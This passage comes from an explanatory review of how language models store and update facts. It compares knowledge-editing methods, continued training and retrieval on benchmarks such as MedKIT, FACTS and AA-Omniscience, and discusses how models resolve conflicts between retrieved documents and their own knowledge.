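Newer methods show the same weakness in recent tests. *SAKE* (2025) edited models that take audio as input. When edits were made one after another, most methods scored below chance (27.5%) on questions about connected knowledge. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on a set of changing Wikidata facts. MEMIT raised accuracy by 38 points on the updated facts and 23 points on paraphrases, but accuracy on multi-hop questions did not improve. MEMOIR, a newer method that keeps edits in an added memory, raised the first two scores by 52 and 38 points but lowered the multi-hop score by 1 point.

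Teaching a fact together with its uses seems to work better. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) placed new facts in background stories and trained models on questions that require several steps of reasoning. These models did better on connected questions than models updated by the comparison methods, and presenting the facts through stories helped on every dataset tested. Scores on earlier facts fell only modestly over five batches of updates. The method is closer to fine-tuning on added inferences than to changing a matrix by formula, and it takes more work for each fact.

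### Why many edits in a row can ruin a model

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" (2022), which introduced MEMIT, showed that ROME did not scale to 10,000 edits. The test used real facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, to edit GPT-J. Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered 26.4% of the questions about those facts and 27.0% of unrelated questions. After ROME made the edits one after another, the model's scores were 21.0% and 0.9%. After MEMIT made them all in one joint calculation, the scores were 96.7% and 26.6%.

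MEMIT's success depended partly on that joint calculation. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit one fact at a time, and scores on neighbouring facts declined continuously, as they had with ROME. However, ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT.

AlphaEdit postpones the decline. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), Suresh and Hariharan confirmed its published scores for editing accuracy and neighbouring facts. The original tests stopped at 3,000 edits. When Suresh and Hariharan went further, in batches of 100, performance degraded after about 5,000 edits, and large numbers of edits also weakened general abilities and the refusal of unsafe requests. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues made one edit at a time, and both AlphaEdit and MEMIT failed on LLaMA3 after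 only 2,000. Joint editing still worked at 10,000. The number of edits a model can take therefore depends on how the developer groups them.

It also depends on the model and the facts. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that LLaMA models scored 0.0 on a trivia test and a mathematics test after just 100 sequential medical edits with MEMIT, and produced unreadable text such as random punctuation. AlphaEdit preserved most of the models' general abilities in the same test.

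Liu and colleagues trace the collapse to growth in the edited weights. They derive upper limits on this growth after t edits:

- edits that ignore earlier ones: growth ≤ a × t
- edits that protect earlier ones, as AlphaEdit's do: growth ≤ b × (1 + ln t)
- one joint calculation over all edits: growth ≤ b

The constants a and b depend on the sizes of the keys and corrections and on how varied the keys are. At 10,000 edits, the limit for edits that protect earlier ones is about ten times the limit for a joint calculation. These limits are worst cases, and the constants can increase as a model nears collapse, but measured weights grew in the same order. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this growth damages the directions a weight matrix amplifies most, on which a model's general abilities closely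 depend. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, and protecting them improved results in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to keep the original weights and use them to work out every edit's key and correction. They then update the edited weights to match a joint calculation over all the edits so far. The match is exact only if the calculations for different layers don't affect one another. With this version of MEMIT, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, gave the new answer for 91.3% of 10,000 CounterFact edits. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits and 70.5% after all 10,000.

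The edits avoided collapse but were unreliable on other measures. The model gave the new answer to only 49.0% of paraphrased prompts. The locality score, based on unrelated prompts, was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. On zsRE, the scores after 10,000 edits were 84.5% for paraphrases and 37.2% for locality. A good result on a general test like MMLU therefore doesn't show that an edited model's other facts are intact.

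### How MedKIT compares the routes

These studies mostly compare one editing method with another. Thede and colleagues' benchmark, MedKIT, compares editing with continued training and retrieval on the same facts, which makes it more useful for judging the effect of the route. Its facts come from HemOnc.org, a curated database of cancer treatments. Each is a finding that one treatment was superior to, inferior to or no different from another for a given condition, setting and outcome.

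The full benchmark contains 6,196 such comparisons. Thede and colleagues tested five open models with 4 or 8 billion weights, two of them adapted to medicine. For the main experiments, they used the 283 comparisons published from 2025 onward, which the models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining. They added these in 48 weekly batches and, after each batch, asked about the new facts in five ways. The table illustrates the five ways with an older comparison of two drug combinations for colon cancer, FULV and IFL.

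| Test | What the model has to do | Average score before updating |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Choose the label for FULV compared with IFL | 35 |
| Paraphrase | Answer the same question in other words | 41 |
| Reversed comparison | Choose the label for IFL compared with FULV | 40 |
| Reasoning | Compare the two in free text | 67 |
| Open recommendation | Recommend a treatment, given only the condition and setting | 47 |

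The first three scores are percentages of correct labels. For the last two tests, GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. Two clinicians also graded 100 of the answers. GPT-4o's grades correlated with the clinicians' average at 0.83 on reasoning and 0.64 on recommendations, about as closely as the clinicians' grades correlated with each other.

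The 12 methods fall into four groups:

- **Changing existing weights:** MEMIT and AlphaEdit.
- **Storing edits separately:** GRACE keeps a table of keys and replacement values, MEMOIR and WISE add memories with a mechanism for deciding when to use them, and IKE adds examples of past edits to the prompt.
- **Continued training:** LoRA-Merge, O-LoRA and SEEKR are forms of LoRA fine-tuning, and SEEKR also repeats earlier examples.
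- **Retrieval:** one system uses BM25, a formula for matching words, one compares vectors, and one has the model write its own search queries.

Thede and colleagues class IKE as knowledge editing, but its updates reach the model through the prompt.

### New facts rarely helped with reasoning

The table shows the average change in score, in points, across the five models. The figures for continued training come from Thede and colleagues' summary. The last two rows are controls, in which the researchers put the correct evidence in the prompt.

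| Method | Update | Paraphrase | Reversed comparison | Reasoning | Open recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | +49 | +36 | +19 | near 0 | near 0 |
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| IKE | +51 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +1 | 0 |
| GRACE | +46 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
| WISE | +14 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| BM25 retrieval | +11 | −0.6 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
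| Vector retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 |
| Correct comparison in the prompt | +60 | +53 | +16 | +20 | +34 |
| Correct study abstract in the prompt | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |

In the detailed results, the three continued-training methods average +59, +47 and +24 on the first three tests, which is higher than the averages in the summary. In both, the gains shrink as the question differs more from the original and disappear on free-text tasks.

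GRACE and MEMOIR both store edits outside the original weights and do well on the original question, but only MEMOIR does well on paraphrases. GRACE probably does worse on them because a paraphrase produces a key that doesn't match the one in its table. An auditor who knew that a fact came from knowledge editing, or even that it was stored in a separate memory, would therefore know little about whether the model could answer a reworded question.

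The reversed comparisons are harder to interpret because 43% of the facts in the full benchmark have the label "no difference", which stays the same when the treatments change places. A model that had learned every label and ignored the order would score about 43%, only 3 points above the starting average. MEMOIR and continued training produced gains of 14 to 24 points, which suggests that the updated models did more than repeat the label for at least some facts.

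The scores on open recommendations probably overstate the failure. The question names neither treatment, and a model could give sound advice without mentioning either. GPT-4o was instructed to give such neutral answers the middle grade, equivalent to 50 points, and the models started at 47. Putting the evidence in the prompt also identified the relevant treatments, so some of the 34–40 point gain may come from that hint rather than from better use of the finding.

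The reasoning test is stronger evidence, because the model is given the names of both treatments and must explain how they compare. Continued training taught most models to choose the right label, but their written comparisons barely improved. Comparisons improved by 19–20 points when the prompt included the correct evidence, so these models could do the task. They seem to have had trouble using what they learned from training on the labels. Zhao and colleagues' results on fine-tuning formats suggest that also training on written comparisons might help.

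### Earlier updates, other facts and general abilities

A method can add new findings to a model but lose earlier ones. Thede and colleagues checked earlier updates after every second batch, using only the questions with fixed labels. They also asked the models about other comparisons, usually from the same area of oncology, and ran a separate set of general tests. The table gives averages over the five models.

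| Method | Latest updates | Earlier updates | Other oncology facts | General competence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKR | +51 | +30 | −4 | 3.5% |
| O-LoRA | +49 | +21 | −6 | 5.1% |
| MEMOIR | +47 | +17 | +2 | 4.6% |
| LoRA-Merge | +39 | +16 | −6 | 5.3% |
| GRACE | +11 | +13 | 0 | 3.6% |
| MEMIT | +11 | −3 | −27 | 35.5% |
| BM25 retrieval | +4 | +2 | 0 | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | −14 | −19 | −38 | 78.7% |

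SEEKR retained the most, probably because it repeats earlier examples, but it still lost about two fifths of its gain. MEMOIR lost nearly two thirds. GRACE kept its small gain because adding an entry to its table does not change the older ones. Retrieval cannot damage the weights because it does not change them.

The average loss on other oncology facts after continued training came mostly from one model. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, one of the two models adapted to medicine, lost 21–31 points, and its written comparisons also became 9–22 points worse. The other four models changed by less than 2 points.

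MEMIT and AlphaEdit severely damaged the models. They reduced general competence and also weakened the ability to follow instructions and required formats, by 39% and 82%. AlphaEdit's result is surprising because it had held up through 3,000 edits elsewhere and through 100 medical edits in *Beyond Memorization*.

The type of fact may be part of the reason. AlphaEdit builds its key from a single subject, such as the lace museum, whereas a MedKIT fact depends on two treatments, a condition, a setting and an outcome. The models may matter too. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's advantage did not carry over uniformly to newer model families, which they attribute to differences in architecture. Thede and colleagues had to adapt the method to chat models, and even their best settings for Llama-3.1-8B failed their own check on unrelated facts. These results are good evidence that direct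 weight editing is fragile outside the conditions it was designed for, but weaker evidence about how well a specialist could make it work on MedKIT facts.

### Why retrieval did so badly

Retrieval's poor scores could mean that the system did not find the right study or that the model did not use it properly. The controls help to separate these problems. Thede and colleagues report that putting the correct evidence in the prompt raised scores by roughly 20 to 50 points on all five tests, while retrieval fell far short of those gains.

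Much of its failure came from the search, which often missed the right abstract. For the original question, BM25 had that abstract in its top three results 40% of the time, and the vector search did 27% of the time. When the right abstract was always in the prompt, accuracy on this question rose by 28 points. If the other results had no effect, BM25 would be expected to raise accuracy by 0.40 × 28, or about 11 points, which matches its actual gain.

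How often search found the right abstract doesn't fully explain the results on the other tests. BM25 found it for 49% of the paraphrased questions. By the same calculation, accuracy should have risen by about 9 points, but it did not rise. The reversed comparisons show a similar gap between expected and actual accuracy. Other abstracts in the search results may have misled the models, though the reported figures don't establish this. For open recommendations, BM25 almost never found the right abstract, because the questions contained no treatment names to match.

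The search was much more accurate when the collection started empty than when it started with all the pre-2025 studies, so part of the difficulty was telling one trial from many similar ones. When the model wrote its own queries, it found more of the right evidence, but its answers hardly improved. Thede and colleagues inspected the failures and found that some searches returned a study of the right disease in the wrong setting, such as metastatic cancer instead of treatment after surgery. In other cases the model had the right study but could not convert its result into the requested comparison.

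These models had trouble reading even the right abstract. The abstract raised accuracy on the original question by 28 points, while a plain statement of the comparison raised it by 60. MEMOIR also raised it by 60 points, without any evidence in the prompt. So for a small model, a fact added by training or by a separate memory can be more reliable than a technical document when the question matches the update, but less reliable when the model has to write a comparison.

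### What small models can and cannot show

MedKIT gave every method facts from the same database and tested it on the same questions, so the source and its quality cannot explain why MEMOIR handled paraphrases and GRACE did not. The main pattern also appeared in models from three families. Open models of this size make such a test possible because researchers can change their weights and repeat the experiment many times, though the full set of runs still took about 7,200 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

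The gaps may differ in size for larger models. Thede and colleagues gave the correct evidence to Claude Opus 4.1, a much more capable model that also reasoned before answering, and compared it with Llama-3.1-8B. On the questions with fixed labels, the stronger model's advantage was smaller than the loss caused by poor search, so a stronger model with the same search system would still give many wrong answers. A stronger model might also search better, but the experiment with self-written queries didn't test this because it used only the small models.

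The questions with fixed labels also required answers without explanation, so a model that had learned "FULV is inferior to IFL" could not write this down before working out the reverse. Reasoning models recover many facts that they cannot recall directly, so they might do better on reversed comparisons after the same training. MedKIT did not test whether they would also use a newly trained fact in a written comparison, as none of the five models went through the updates with extended reasoning turned on.

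## The same models answering from memory, with search and with a document

MedKIT compared routes in small models, using facts from one medical database. FACTS, a suite of tests from Google, covers frontier models and general knowledge. It scores models on questions they have to answer from memory, questions they can research with a search tool, and long answers that have to stick to a supplied document. A March issue of the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest from memory (78.9%) and with search (85.6%), and GPT-5.2 scored highest with documents (76.2%). Each score comes from a different set of questions, so comparing them doesn't show which route is more reliable.

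### Newer models answering from memory

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers newer models, though only from memory. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, asks them hard questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer costs nothing. The company also publishes a hallucination rate:

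hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The table combines these figures with others from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Shares that the company does not give directly are calculated from the other numbers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4–5% | 37–38% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 48 |
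| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but Fable's share of right answers was 20 points higher, and it gave about 11 times as many wrong ones. They tie only because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. Argon would lead 44 to 24 if wrong answers counted double, and Fable would lead 68 to 48 if they didn't count.

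Scores have risen quickly. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the original version of the test with a net score of 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the scores understate the improvement.

### How FACTS builds and grades its tests

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe the suite, which also includes a test about images.

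The memory test, Parametric, has 2,104 short questions on subjects that interest many users, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, so it was probably in the models' pretraining data. To keep the test hard, the researchers tested candidate questions on five open models without search and kept only those that all five got wrong. Three people then checked each question and answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each response three times, marking it correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown.

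The Search test has 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps to answer, such as which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. People wrote 328 of the questions, and the researchers generated the rest from Wikipedia and from Google's database of facts about people, places and things. The researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search. All the models use the same search engine, Brave, and the models averaged between three and five searches per question. Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the answers.

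For the Grounding test, people wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, such as a request to summarise a study of pregnancy outcomes. The model has to write a long answer using only the document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each accept an answer only if the document supports every claim that needs support, and the score is the average of their verdicts. An answer that avoids the request also fails, so a model can't score well by being vague.

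Google DeepMind (2025) announced results for 15 models on 9 December, and the table shows eight of them. The scores are percentages, with margins of error between 1.5 and 3.3 points.

| Model | Memory | Search | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
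| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |

### Why one column cannot be subtracted from another

Gemini 3 Pro scores 7 points higher with search than from memory, and Claude 4.5 Opus scores 43 points higher. These differences don't reliably measure how much search helps, because the memory and search columns cover different questions, which the researchers selected in different ways.

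Gemini 2.5 Flash's columns differ by 29 points, but search must have added nearly 60 points on the Search questions. The researchers had removed every question it got right without search, so its score from memory was zero when they chose the set. A second attempt from memory would probably produce a few right answers by luck. For one group of questions, however, the researchers also discarded those that Gemini could answer with ordinary search tools, which makes search look less useful than it would on an unselected set.

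Cheng and colleagues report one comparison with and without search on the same questions. Before the final filtering, Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of one large group of two-step questions without search and 38% with it. So the apparent benefit of search for Gemini models is 8, 29 or nearly 60 points, depending on the questions and the model version.

A model with a search tool can still use its memory. It may recall the creator of *The Sopranos* and look up only the films, so the search column measures memory and search combined.

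The document column uses a different standard for success. The other two tests require one short correct answer, but a response fails Grounding if it contains a single unsupported claim. If a response made 20 claims and each had an independent 98% chance of being supported, it would pass 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Gemini 3 Pro's score of 69.0 therefore doesn't mean that 31% of its claims went beyond the document.

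The judges also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which people had accepted. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about 77% of the responses and GPT-5 about 64%, an average of roughly 70%. Flash accepted about half of the responses that people had rejected, and GPT-5 accepted about a third. If the judges make similar errors on the full test, the scores in this column are several points too low.

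### How declining to answer changes the scores

The memory and search columns count a declined question the same as a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report *attempted accuracy*, the share of right answers among the questions a model tried to answer:

attempted accuracy = accuracy / (1 − share declined)

When answering from memory, GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions, got 16.0% right and about 16% wrong. OpenAI's o4 mini declined 10.5%, got 20.4% right and about 69% wrong. So o4 mini has the higher ordinary accuracy, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Under Artificial Analysis' scoring rule, GPT-5 mini would score about 0 and o4 mini about −49.

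Differences in how often models decline to answer explain some of the gaps between their scores but not others. With search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 10.6 points higher than Claude 4.5 Opus because Opus declined 16.9% of the questions and Gemini only 4.4%. They were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted, at 88.2% for Opus and 87.6% for Gemini. From memory, Opus was right on only 35.5% of the questions it attempted and Gemini on 77.6%, a 42-point gap that has little to do with how often they declined.

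Attempted accuracy also has a weakness, because it covers only the questions each model answers. A model that answered only the ten easiest could score 100%. Attempted accuracy is more useful alongside the share of questions declined than as a replacement for accuracy.

### Retrieving text that the model has already trained on

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, trained five models of 6.4 to 77.8 billion weights on web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and mathematical text. Like Singh and colleagues, they used the same datasets for retrieval. For each test question, a search system found related passages, a second model reordered them, and the best ones went into the input.

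On the multiple-choice test MMLU, retrieval improved all five models:

| Weights | From memory | With retrieval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 11.9 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 9.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 7.9 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.5 |

The smaller models had seen only part of the datasets in training, so retrieval could have helped by supplying new text. To check, the researchers let the smallest model retrieve only the text it had trained on. It scored 58.6%, so familiar text accounted for about five sixths of the gain. That is close to Singh and colleagues' result.

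To express the benefit in terms of training, Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores from memory:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.69 / (1 + e^(−0.80 × (log₁₀ C − 22.39)))

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, and 0.25 is the score from random guessing. The curve levels off at 0.94, the researchers' estimate of the best achievable score. According to the curve, the smallest model would have needed 5.3 times as much pretraining computation to score as well without retrieval as it did with it. The average for the five models was 4.9 times, and the figure for the largest was 2.9. That last figure is the least certain, because it requires extending the curve well beyond any model the researchers trained.

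Retrieval didn't consistently help more with remembering facts than with reasoning. On average, adding it was equivalent to using 6.2 times the computation in science and mathematics, 3.5 times in the social sciences and 2.5 times in the humanities. In the smallest model, accuracy rose by 21.1 points in medical genetics, 17.9 in philosophy and 16.8 in college physics. Fang and colleagues suggest that longer input may help partly by giving the model more computation before it answers. The filler experiments by Gekhman and colleagues make this plausible, and a test with irrelevant passages of the same length would show how much the extra computation contributes.

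Some passages might have contained the test questions. The researchers found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, in the datasets. Removing the overlapping documents barely changed the benefit on MMLU and reduced it on MATH-500, though a substantial gain remained.

They then compared results on four tests using Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data probably included much of the same text. SimpleQA covers short, obscure facts, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. Part of the gain they report comes from *voting*, in which the model answers several times and a program picks the most common answer. The table separates this from the effect of retrieval.

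| Test | Memory | Memory with voting | Retrieval | Retrieval with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.5% | not tested | 74.0% | not tested |
| MATH-500 | 48.7% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 64.3% |
| MMLU | 71.6% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 81.0% |
| GPQA | 30.6% | 31.4% | 34.8% | 36.1% |

Retrieval alone added 72.5 points on SimpleQA but only 4 to 8 on the other tests. Within GPQA, it added nearly 8 points in physics and less than 1 in biology.

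Even after training, the model can therefore use a great deal of the information in the text only when it reads the passage, not when it answers from its weights. The experiment doesn't show whether that information is missing from the weights or the model fails to recall it. It also can't show exactly how much Llama's own training left unused, because nobody outside Meta knows which of these documents the model was trained on.

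Results on SimpleQA also depended on which text the model could retrieve, though less than on whether it had retrieval at all. Llama scored 55.4% with a widely used 2023 copy of Wikipedia, 59.1% with a common 2025 version, and 69.0% with the researchers' own 2025 version, which kept more of the tables and information boxes. Adding the other web pages that SimpleQA's writers had cited as sources raised the score to 85.2%. An auditor who records only that a fact came from retrieval would miss this difference of about 30 points.

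Text that is better for pretraining may be no better for retrieval. In earlier work, a model pretrained on DCLM, a large collection of web pages, scored 53.4% on MMLU, while one pretrained on FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational pages, scored 42.9%. When Llama retrieved text from these collections instead, it scored 76.4% with DCLM and 76.6% with FineWeb-edu.

### Differences between models and differences between routes

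Scores within one FACTS column are comparable because every model gets the same questions and graders. Across the 15 models, accuracy ranged from 15.8% to 76.4% from memory, a spread of 61 points, and from 60.0% to 83.8% with search, a spread of 24. The spreads in attempted accuracy were similar, at 59 and 23 points, so differences in caution do not explain why the spread is wider from memory. The choice of memory questions may exaggerate that wider spread, because the researchers removed every question that open models could answer, which probably hurts weaker models most.

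The order of the models also changes between routes, so a model's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second from memory and thirteenth with search, while GPT-5 mini came fourteenth from memory and seventh with search. o3 came fourth both from memory and with search, but fourteenth with documents.

Fang and colleagues tested five models of different sizes on MMLU, with and without retrieval. A model with retrieval always scored slightly higher than the next larger model answering from memory, but lower than the model two sizes up. From memory, the largest model scored 27.6 points higher than the smallest, more than twice the biggest gain from retrieval. For broad academic knowledge, the choice of model can matter more than the route.

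For obscure facts, the route can matter more than the choice of model. Retrieval raised Llama's score on SimpleQA from 1.5% to 74.0%, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the 15 models on FACTS' memory test. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison is rough, but few improvements to the model itself could add much more than 72 points.

Models answering by the same route can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both answered AA-Omniscience from memory, and one gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions while the other did so for 2%. Judging an answer given from memory therefore also requires knowing which model gave it and how readily that model declines questions it can't answer correctly.

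## Retrieved documents that contradict what the model knows

A model that reads the Tarn Street Lace Museum's leaflet may already have a different opening year stored in its weights. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*. Retrieval helps in a conflict only if the model follows the leaflet when it is right and keeps its own answer when the leaflet is wrong. Most tests therefore measure how accurately models answer in conflicts, including those where the document is false.

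### ClashEval's altered passages

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested six models, all since superseded, on more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a passage containing the answer, which they altered by varying amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. A name such as Bob Green became Rob Greene (a slight change), Bilgorn Grevalle (a significant one) or Blob Lawnface (a comical one).

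Each model answered first without a passage and then with each version of the passage. The researchers measured a model's confidence in its first answer by averaging the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a model produced "1974" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its confidence would be the square root of 0.9 × 0.8, or about 85%.

The table covers cases where only one of the two sources was right. In the remaining cases the model gave some other answer.

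| Model | Memory right, passage wrong: kept its answer | Memory right, passage wrong: followed the passage | Memory wrong, passage right: followed the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

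When a passage contradicted GPT-4o's correct answer, the model adopted the passage's wrong answer more than 60% of the time. Models were less likely to accept an altered passage when the alteration was larger. For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the original passage gave 30 mg. With the passage in front of it, GPT-4o answered 30 mg, and it also accepted 45 mg when the researchers changed the figure. When they changed it to 3 mg or 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg again.

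Models also followed the passage more often when they were less confident. In the three models whose token probabilities are available, a 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of following the passage by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the type of question.

The models deferred to the retrieved text partly because the standard prompt told them to use it to answer the question. They deferred less when a looser prompt invited them to use their own judgment. In a separate run, adding four related passages cut the rate at which GPT-4o followed a wrong passage from 58% to 38%. But extra passages made models less accurate when the main passage was right, with Claude Opus's accuracy falling from 93.9% to 84.3%.

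### Newer models and the three regimes

Newer models still abandon correct answers when a document contradicts them. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions in health, economics and psychology that all five could answer from memory. For each question, a language model wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting the most plausible wrong option. With this article in the prompt, the models chose the wrong option in most cases. They were misled least often on an older test whose documents make openly absurd claims. The GPT and Claude models kept their own answers most often, and every model did so more often when it also told the user about the conflict.

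Other studies have found models far more stubborn, or far more compliant. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that these results seem to disagree because researchers have studied three different situations:

- The model sees one document and a question. What matters most is how coherent and assertive the document is.
- The model's own answer is also in play, for instance because it has just stated it. What matters most is how well the model knows the fact.
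- The instructions determine which source the model should use.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from the test of famous and obscure subjects in *When Not to Trust Language Models* and wrote a false sentence for each, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In the second situation, the model answered the question, then read "New source disagrees" and the false sentence. In the third, which used 100 questions, Venkata instructed the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence.

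| Model | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

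Instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence. Instructing them to use their own knowledge, with the same questions and the same false sentence, lowered the rate at which they followed it by 29 to 94 percentage points. Gemini could resist the sentence when told to, so its near-total deference in the other tests was default behavior.

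The evidence for the other two situations is weaker. The models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly from memory, so they often exchanged one wrong answer for another. The second test also included a warning that a source disagreed, which may have made the models more resistant whether or not they had stated an answer. The claim about coherence rests on a comparison of earlier studies. Models kept their own answers 47% of the time in a study where researchers had swapped names in a passage, and followed fluent counter-evidence 96% of the time in another, but those studies also used different models.

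### What an ideal reader would do

None of these rates shows how often a model *should* follow a document. That depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose that memory is right with probability p and the document with probability q, and that their errors are independent. If the two give different answers and exactly one is right, either the document is right and memory wrong, with probability q(1 − p), or the reverse, with probability p(1 − q). Therefore

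odds for the document = q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

Suppose the model is right about 90% of facts (p = 0.9) and the document about 80% (q = 0.8). When they disagree, the odds in favour of the document are 0.08 to 0.18, so it is right about 31% of the time. The odds favour the document whenever q is greater than p, so an ideal reader follows whichever source is more reliable on that kind of question.

This version does not account for which answer the document gives. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives a more general rule based on Bayes' theorem. For two competing answers, it amounts to multiplying the odds above by w/e, where w is the share of the model's remaining doubt that falls on the document's answer and e is the share of the source's errors that would produce that answer.

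Suppose the model is 90% sure that the museum opened in 1974, and a leaflet with q = 0.8 gives 1947. If half of the model's doubt falls on 1947 (w = 0.5) and a tenth of the leaflet's errors would produce that year (e = 0.1), w/e is 5 and the leaflet's chance of being right rises to 69%. If the leaflet instead gives 1612, w might be 0.001 and e 0.05, which puts its chance of being right below 1%. It may therefore be reasonable for a model to accept a passage that gives a dose of 45 mg and reject the same passage when it gives 300 mg.

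### How real models depart from the rule

The models in ClashEval were less likely to follow a document when they were more confident in their own answer, but the effect was too weak. An ideal reader would switch from following the document to keeping its own answer once p exceeded q. From the lowest confidence to the highest, these models became only 10 to 45 percentage points less likely to follow the document.

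The models' confidence was also a poor estimate of p. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 67.5% over all the questions, while its accuracy from memory was 46.7%. On questions about names, its confidence averaged 84.7% and its accuracy was 44.5%. When a document with q = 0.8 contradicts the model on a question about names, using the confidence figure as p gives the document a 42% chance of being right, and using the accuracy figure gives it an 83% chance. Deferring to the document may therefore be sensible given the model's actual accuracy, even if it looks excessive given the model's confidence.

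The models also had no information about how reliable the passages were. For the numerical questions, ten of the eleven versions of each passage were wrong, whereas a reference work is usually right. If q were 0.98, the document would be right in 84% of its conflicts even with a model whose p was 0.9. The models followed wrong passages 61% of the time, but this could reflect a reasonable habit of deferring to documents that does badly in an unusual test. Wu, Wu and Zou warn that their figures do not represent error rates in ordinary use.

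Kawada and Kellis measured how much weight a model gives to its own earlier preference between two answers, a quantity that depends less on q. They recorded the probability of each answer before and after a user or a tool proposed one of them. For a Bayesian reader, doubling the original odds between the answers doubles the final odds, which corresponds to a weight of 1. In nine open models doing arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65.

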